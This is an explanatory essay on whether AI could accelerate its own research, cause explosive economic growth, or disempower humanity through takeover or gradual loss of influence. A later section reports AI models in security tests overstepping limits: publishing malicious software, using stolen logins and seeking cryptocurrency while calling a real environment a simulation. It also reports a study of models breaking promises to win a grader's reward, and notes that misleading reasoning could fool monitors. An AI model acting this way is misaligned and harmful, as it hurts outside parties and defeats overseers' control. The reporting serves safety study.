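Cotra works out what the doubling of progress implies about Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better software. If software normally supplies half of all progress and the other half stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If it normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.

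Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, a two- to threefold increase in research effort takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the increase. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would now have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to each of them doing ten days of work in every calendar day.

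Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x, close to Cotra's figure. There are good reasons to distrust such reports. A poll of 130 staff in March gave a median of 4x, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to them as working four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

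If it seems incredible that AI makes researchers ten times as productive, that is a reason to think METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration. But the strictest version of the argument about scarce computing power can't be right if METR's estimate is correct, because it limits how much faster researchers can speed up progress. In the ten-day project, where half the time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of software progress. On Cotra's assumptions, software at Anthropic may already be improving faster than that. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

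### Can AI do the research itself?

AI could raise productivity tenfold by doing what researchers tell it to do. For the loop to run without people, AI would also have to decide what to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) contains evidence on both abilities.

The evidence that AI can carry out instructions is strong. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Kwa argues in a METR note that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's productivity.

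Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and the goal was fixed in advance, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

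In a harder experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap they closed between a strong model supervised by a weak one and the same model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

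Anthropic's evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to go off course, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model acted as judge and could see how the session ended. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But this selection favoured the models. In 127 other cases, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who let the models make every decision would therefore often lose a good idea.

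P-Zero's preliminary results are more favourable to AI, but they cover only tasks whose outcomes are easy to check. In Epoch AI's November tests of office work, models given research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas. Both findings can hold, because a researcher can be excellent at choosing the next experiment within a known approach and still fail to invent a new one. The agents in Anthropic's safety experiment also had a score to improve, and many research questions have no such score.

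AI's successes in mathematics don't settle whether it can invent training methods. A company can check a training method, just as Lean can check a proof, but each check requires a training run. A model can try thousands of proofs with little computing power, whereas even a few large training runs would use up a research budget. Judgement about which methods to test therefore matters most for large runs, where computing power is scarcest.

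Anthropic argues that AI may not need much originality to speed up progress. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If this is right, AI could take over most of the work while people supply the occasional big idea. Progress would then be much faster, but people would still limit it, as they already do at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

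### One faster year or a continuing acceleration?

A doubled pace fits two explanations. Coding agents may have given Anthropic a single large gain, with progress then continuing at about twice the old rate. Or the gain may be the start of a loop in which each better model speeds up work on the next. Cotra's calculation that progress could lead to superintelligence within a year holds only if the acceleration compounds.

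The two explanations imply different results for 2027. After a single gain, scores would keep rising at about twice the old rate. In a loop with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, software progress would become 23% faster with every doubling of software quality, even if Anthropic added chips no faster than before. One year of data from one company isn't enough to show which explanation is right. People at Anthropic still choose the problems and set the direction of research, which makes a single gain the more likely explanation for now. But Claude's suggestions for the next step improved between November 2025 and April 2026, so this could change.

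Even a one-time increase in research speed would make distant abilities arrive sooner. If a dangerous ability were 50 years of research away at the old pace, it would be 25 years away at twice that pace.

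## Could automation make economic growth explode?

Better AI cannot speed up a whole economy if the rest of production lags behind, because people also need food, houses and nursing care. Economists call growth "explosive" when it is roughly ten times as fast as usual. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set the threshold at 30% a year, which would double world output in about 32 months. In most models of growth, explosive growth is impossible as long as production needs people, but becomes possible once machines can do every task, including making more machines.

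### Why the need for people limits growth

A common model of the economy is:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital (machines and buildings) and *A* is the level of technology. Investment can increase a country's capital but not its number of workers. If a country doubles its capital with the same number of workers, output rises by only 23% (2^0.3), because many of the new machines have nobody to run them. The next doubling requires twice as much investment and again raises output by only 23%.

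So far, people have had to do the research that improves technology. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth slowly accelerated. The link between output and population growth broke around 1900, when birth rates fell in the richer countries.

If AI could do any job, companies could buy more labour the way they buy machines. Doubling machines and AI workers together would double output, which would pay for the next doubling, and research would make each doubling quicker. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Growth would then accelerate as long as doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by more than 60% before that productivity gain, because the two effects together would more than double output (1.6 × 1.25 = 2).

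Growth could pass 30% even without new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. For that to happen in an economy that invests a fifth of its output, an AI that did an average American's work would have to cost less than about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that it would cost almost exactly that at 2023 prices, assuming it needed as much computing power as a human brain. If the brain is ten times as powerful as they assumed, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would cut them tenfold in about eight years. The estimate leaves out the robot bodies needed for physical work.

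### Hanson's factory argument

Hanson forecasts an economy that doubles every few months, because a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The whole economy could double that fast if factories could make everything that factories need. But factories also need people to run them, and the number of people takes decades to double. Human-level AI would remove that limit. Hanson expects shortages of energy or raw materials to slow growth eventually, but only after the economy has become much larger.

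Doubling would probably take longer than a few months, because a factory's sales also have to pay for steel, parts and electricity, and the suppliers need factories of their own. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that all the capital in the American economy is worth about 2.5 years of output. At today's productivity, doubling it would take two and a half years even if people consumed nothing. Much of that capital is housing, which robots don't need, so an economy of machines might double sooner. Even a doubling every two and a half years would count as explosive growth.

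Building things also takes longer than copying software. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that a company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. The industrial explosion would therefore start later than a software feedback loop and run more slowly.

Hanson's estimate of when this might happen predates today's language models. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used historical trends to estimate that the world might switch to a fast mode of growth in about a century and a half, close to the 2150 date he still gave more than twenty years later. The factory argument doesn't depend on the date and would apply equally if human-level AI arrived in 2035.

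### How a few human tasks can hold back everything else

Hanson assumes that machines can do everything. If they can do most things but not all, the remaining human tasks can hold back the whole economy. The economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's time, but the musicians' wages have to keep up with those of factory workers, whose output has multiplied. As machines make some things cheap, spending shifts to whatever still needs people. Slides published by the Hoover Institution (2025) describe an extreme case in which the tasks done by workers dwindle towards nothing, yet workers still earn two thirds of national income because those tasks are scarce and essential.

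Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. Charles Jones calls the human tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. One illustration is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, even though a computer can do them instantly.

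A simple formula shows how much a weak link can matter:

*Y* = 1 ÷ (*s*/*x* + (1 − *s*)/*z*)

Machines do a share *s* of the tasks and produce *x* on each, while people do the rest and produce *z* on each. Before automation, every task produces 1, so total output is 1. If machines do half the tasks (*s* = 0.5) and become ten times as productive (*x* = 10), output is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Output can never pass 2, however productive the machines become, because people still produce only 1 on each of their tasks.

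| Share of tasks machines do | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | No limit | No limit, and workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no cap | no cap |

In the last column, people whose tasks have been automated move to the remaining tasks. If machines do 90% of the tasks, ten times as many people can work on each remaining one, which raises *z* to 10 and the cap from 10 to 100. This assumes that displaced workers are as good at their new tasks as at their old ones, but retraining an accountant as an electrician, for example, takes years and may not work.

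The caps also depend on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The formula uses an elasticity of 0.5. If machines do 90% of the tasks and workers move to the rest, an elasticity of 0.3 lowers the cap from 100 to about 27, and one of 0.7 raises it to more than 2,000. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main calculations. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but for substitution between capital and labour in general, which isn't quite the same as substitution between tasks.

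Jones and Tonetti count mental work as a third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free AI for all of that work would raise output by only 19%. But their calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If those workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, and did them as well as the people already doing them, output would rise by almost 50%. That would still be a one-time gain, and growth would slow again afterwards unless machines took over more tasks.

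### An explosion that takes decades

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. In their slower case, machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2%.

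In this slower case, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if 3% of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. The two paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years".

In the faster case, machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real income can't be infinite, so this result means only that the model breaks down once growth is extremely fast. The simulated economy starts in 2020 already growing by 4.2% a year per person, much faster than the American economy has grown since, so if the faster case does describe the future, it is starting later than simulated.

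The measurements behind both cases are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each period. Using its answers, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

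*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it puts automation much earlier than Jones does. Bayesian Investor and Jones disagree partly about AI itself, and a model fitted to the history of tractors and computers can't settle that.

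In other recent models, explosive growth also depends on whether any human task remains essential. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), production generates data, which lets machines take over more tasks. Growth explodes in this model if all sectors are alike and investment never stops. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that even with unlimited computing power, people would still be needed if machines could never do one essential physical task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI must also get cheaper. If AI gets smarter but costs as much to run, the number of AIs doing research stays fixed, and a fixed number can't keep growth going.

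### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the case for explosive growth. They judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth if AI can do most or all human work.

Governments could restrict AI, for example by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. But the economic and military rewards of using it would be enormous, and restrictions on technology have failed before. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted the export of machines to stop rivals from adopting its industrial methods. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain used the technology freely at home.

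Shortages of land, energy or equipment could limit growth. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities cover less than 2% of habitable land, so physical limits leave room for output to grow at least a hundredfold. How fast an economy can build is more uncertain. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so explosive growth would have to be twice as fast as the best modern precedent.

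Automation could also be slow. If output grew 10,000-fold over 80 years, annual growth would average only 12%. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the transition could plausibly take at most about 30 to 40 years. That looks overconfident given how little anyone knows about the hardest physical tasks.

Unreliable AI would also limit growth, because people would have to supervise it. Even if a quarter of tasks still needed people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were only one third, output could grow eightfold. People may also prefer human therapists and teachers, as they still prefer watching human chess players, but this would still leave room for a large increase in output.

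The remaining objections are that research may become too hard, that statistics may miss the growth, that physics imposes limits, and that earlier inventions never caused an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the last objection is a good argument about most inventions. But electricity and computers still needed people to work with them, and AI that could replace people would not.

They nevertheless estimate that if AGI arrives this century, the chance of explosive growth this century is only about 50%. Nine weak objections can add up. If each independently had a 10% chance of being decisive, the chance that at least one was decisive would be 61%. The true figure is probably lower because the objections overlap. For example, several objections fail together if human tasks matter less than economists think.

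### What investors expect

Interest rates might show whether investors expect any of this. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so lenders would demand higher interest in either case. In the standard theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises by about two percentage points for each extra point of expected growth and by one point for each extra point of annual extinction risk. Investors who were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 10% would demand about 16 points more.

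*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) develops this argument. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

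*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how yields on American government bonds (the interest rates implied by their prices) responded to 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

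Investors evidently react to AI, but in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. Taken literally, their reaction implies that good news about AI makes them expect slightly slower growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or a slightly lower chance of extinction or of unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. For instance, AI might enrich shareholders while leaving buyers of safe bonds worse off, or it might improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer.

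Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper's abstract describing a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If that is possible, low rates are poor evidence that investors expect ordinary growth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell after companies released AI models that they kept under their own control, but rose after they released models that anyone could download.

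High share prices are just as ambiguous. They may reflect expected profits, but investors may also be buying AI shares as insurance against an AI boom that leaves them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents largely wrote, models this insurance motive. Even a clear market signal would not test the second prediction, because a 50-year interest rate observed in 2026 covers only the years to 2076, when that prediction's window opens.

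### What growth figures can show

Growth statistics cover only the past, and in an economy with weak links, most of the growth from automation comes near the end of the process. Suppose machines take over one more percentage point of tasks each year, starting from zero, and do them at no cost. If displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, output is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its starting level, where *s* is the share of tasks automated.

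| Years since the start | Share of tasks machines do | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 2% |
| 75 | 75% | 4% |
| 90 | 90% | 11% |
| 95 | 95% | 25% |
| 98 | 98% | 100% |

After 50 years, machines do half of all work, and economic growth is similar to that of an ordinary year in the 20th century. Growth passes 30% only after machines do 96% of the tasks, or 92% if displaced workers move, so an economist who watched only GDP would have little warning.

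If machines were taking over another five percentage points of tasks each year, economic growth would exceed 5% from the start. Growth is slower than that, so such rapid automation is probably not happening across the whole economy now. Most economists expect ordinary growth in 2050, but that would be compatible with an explosion in 2080, in 2150 or never. The share of tasks that still needs people, and whether machines are starting to take over the hardest ones, would be better evidence of whether an explosion is coming.

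GDP could also grow slowly while the physical world changed quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes economic growth from growth in factories, machines and infrastructure. As manufactured goods get cheaper, slow-growing services can make up more of GDP and hold down measured growth even while robots multiply. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise note that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if GDP didn't.

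## How could an economic change become a threat to humanity?

Economic growth becomes a threat to humanity if people lose control of the machines that produce it; growth alone, however fast, takes nothing away from them. They could lose control in two main ways. AI systems could seize power because their goals conflict with what people want, or people could gradually give power away as companies and governments find they no longer need human workers, taxpayers or soldiers. The gradual loss would start with job displacement, but a seizure could happen while the economy still looked ordinary.

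### Six steps to a takeover

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument that AI could seize power into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they could do with more power.

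Such a system could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers, and nobody able to switch the system off. An AI whose goal differed from what its developers intended could therefore have a reason to resist them. Carlsmith contrasts this with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

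Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
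| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two premises look stronger in December 2026 than they did in 2021. AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, and companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Carlsmith doubted the second premise mainly because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work, with no single system making plans. Developers have mostly built general systems that make plans instead.

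The third premise concerns how developers train AI: they reward behaviour they can measure, but can't directly choose the goals behind it. Carlsmith still put the premise below even odds. Developers would test for signs of power-seeking, could limit what a system can access, and would face lawsuits and public anger if they released something dangerous. A dangerous system might still be released if it hid its aims, if it was very profitable, or if a careless company feared losing to a rival.

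A trillion dollars of damage is roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, which would be terrible but would leave people in charge. For the fifth premise to hold, AI systems would also have to overcome strong resistance. Acquiring chips, factories and money takes time and leaves traces, and people would have other AI systems to help them fight back. Governments might also restrict the technology sharply after early disasters. Nuclear accidents led the United States to use much less nuclear power than it otherwise would have.

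Carlsmith thinks such corrections could fail if AI improves too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, or if a system behaves well until people are too weak to stop it. People could also lose control to many AIs without any one of them taking over, just as chimpanzees have no say in how people run the world even though no one person rules it.

### How much the date matters

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. Low guesses for every premise gave a total of about 1%, and high guesses gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

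Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can understate the risk. Anyone who never gives a single premise more than 90% can't get above about 53% for all six, however strong the argument is (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). A power-seeking AI could also cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For example, researchers might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The figures are best treated as an illustration of how the argument works.

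To see the effect of a longer horizon, suppose that people will certainly be able to build such systems by 2226, so the probability of the first premise rises from 65% to 100%. If the other five stay the same, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.9%, and extending the horizon further adds nothing. The third premise has much more influence. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double the original total to 10.3%, while lowering it to 10% would cut the total to 1.3%. The same changes to the fifth premise would have the same effects.

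The date therefore affects when the danger begins much more than how large it is, unless the other premises change with it, which they might. Decades of extra research could make safe systems easier to build, which would make the third premise less likely. A sudden jump in ability would leave less time to correct mistakes, which would make the fifth more likely. Someone who expects such systems in 2150 can reasonably worry less than someone who expects them in 2030, but only if people use the extra 120 years to prepare.

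### Does ability bring power?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater capability does not by itself give AI power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as more technology of this kind. They accept that its capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, but argue that a system gains power only if it gets access to money, machines or weapons. They would put most of the effort into controlling that access, and much less into giving AI the right goals.

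Engineers already know many ways to keep a program under control. They can give it access only to what its task requires, stop it automatically when it exceeds a limit, make its actions reversible and audit what it has done. Organisations also test a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

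They expect the market to reward such caution. Waymo, which had a reputation for putting safety first, came out ahead of other developers of self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they accept that this doesn't work everywhere. A car crash is easy to trace to the company responsible for the car. The harm that social media does is much harder to trace to a product, and companies have had less reason to prevent it. The essay also leaves out military AI, where governments may have the strongest reasons to give machines dangerous powers.

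Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. They compare this risk to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question.

### What AI models did in 2026

Nobody can predict precisely how AI will develop, but researchers learned something about its behaviour from security tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computers. Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents in September 2026. Each model's task was to find a secret on a fictional target's machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

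The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published malicious software in a public library that programmers use, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Along the way, it needed a phone number to get an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. This is a small example of the pattern Carlsmith describes, in which an ordinary goal leads a system to look for resources nobody meant it to have.

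In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents in July, when the company considered them closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept pursuing a task even when it could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other models or tried to hide what they had done.

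The incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and its new monitors reliably block this kind of behaviour. But an ordinary safeguard failed because of a simple mistake, and Anthropic did not discover a January incident until August. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning would have misled it too.

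Cutting off the internet isn't always enough. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Testers also sometimes give a model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one such test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 used its access to take unauthorised actions.

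More capable systems may also be better aligned, for instance because they understand more of what people want. Anthropic's results offer some support for this. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in this test.

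Another study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), investigated whether models learn to seek high scores from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training, instead of doing what their developers want. It found that this tendency grew with training. The tendency is normally invisible, because a model that aims for a high score behaves identically to one that aims to do the job properly whenever the grader rewards a proper job.

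To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training and used invented documents to give them false beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and a second copy learned the reverse. Each then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

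| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If this tendency is common, it weakens the argument that organisations will try out AI on minor work first. A model that seeks high scores will do well in any trial it takes to be scored, and the trial won't reveal what it would do otherwise. However, the versions that Højmark and colleagues tested had received no safety training, so they differed from the o3 that the public used, and the effect varied by task. Seeking a good score also isn't the same as seeking power. A model might please its grader to protect some other goal, but the experiment can't distinguish that from seeking the score for its own sake.

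Both findings make Carlsmith's third premise more plausible, because they show how a model can look fit for use and still act against its developers' wishes. Neither is much evidence for the fifth, since breaking into a database falls far short of disempowering humanity. Anthropic also responded much as Carlsmith hoped people would respond to early failures, by publishing what happened, adding new tests and improving its monitoring. It admits that its earlier tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it has not found a single root cause.

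People could also cause a catastrophe with an AI that does exactly what they ask, which Carlsmith's total leaves out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would rather strengthen defences elsewhere, such as email filters and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but they concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that governments have done little of this so far. Since attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, a disaster of this kind could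 come long before AI has changed the economy much.

### When companies and governments stop needing people

Humanity could also lose power without any AI disobeying anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought.
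3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where companies or governments already profit from harming people, AI will help them do it more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps not even enough to survive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

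The second step is the least familiar, because economies have always needed human work. Thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas help supply a customer's coffee because the customer can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, workers receive most of the national income, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI did the work, the income would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to produce what everyone else wants.

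Governments need people too. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on what people earn and spend. A general strike would soon bankrupt it. If companies that run AI paid $90 of every $100 instead, the government could ignore the strike. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil states, whose rulers don't depend on taxing the public and can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Historically, the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights.

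Even dictators need human police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that follow orders would remove this check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

In this argument, job displacement is the first stage of the threat. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes widespread use of AI pushing people out of paid work and then leaving them unable to afford basic necessities. Job displacement on this scale has not begun, even if AI caused the whole gap in young Americans' employment.

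Unemployment might also give little warning. Weak-link models of economic growth imply that workers can keep a large share of income as long as a few essential tasks still need people, and a strike would still hurt. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. Economic disempowerment therefore depends on roughly the same condition as explosive growth, that machines do nearly all tasks. Political disempowerment could come sooner, because a government would only have to automate its police, army and offices.

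People could lose their influence while growth was high, crime was low and public services were excellent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs. People would be in danger only later, if businesses run by AI began to outbid them for land and energy and nobody had the power to stop it.

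Better-aligned AI would do less to prevent this than to prevent an AI takeover. Even if every system did what its owner asked, the owners could eventually no longer need anyone else.

### Could voters stop it?

The obvious remedy, which is economically possible, is for voters to tax the AI companies and share out the money. People could live on a basic income or on shares in the companies, and most might be richer than they are now.

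Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer need their taxes or labor. A future government could cut the payments, and people could no longer put pressure on it by striking. Owning shares might not protect them either. England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

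The oil states show that this danger is real but not inevitable. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place beforehand, though it doesn't show that they would survive if the state didn't need its citizens' work at all.

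People might also resist these changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their account, each change reinforces the next, whereas in history people organise, protest and change course. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could cause political upheaval before the AI exists.

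This is a good objection to treating the process as automatic, but it is less reassuring about the result, because social conflict can end badly and Jedlička does not predict that it will end well. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why opposition might fail. A company that keeps its human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. Opposition may also come too late, because voters, strikers and soldiers have the most influence while the economy and the state still need them, and they may not feel threatened until they have lost much of that influence.

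### One disaster or many small ones

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much damage.

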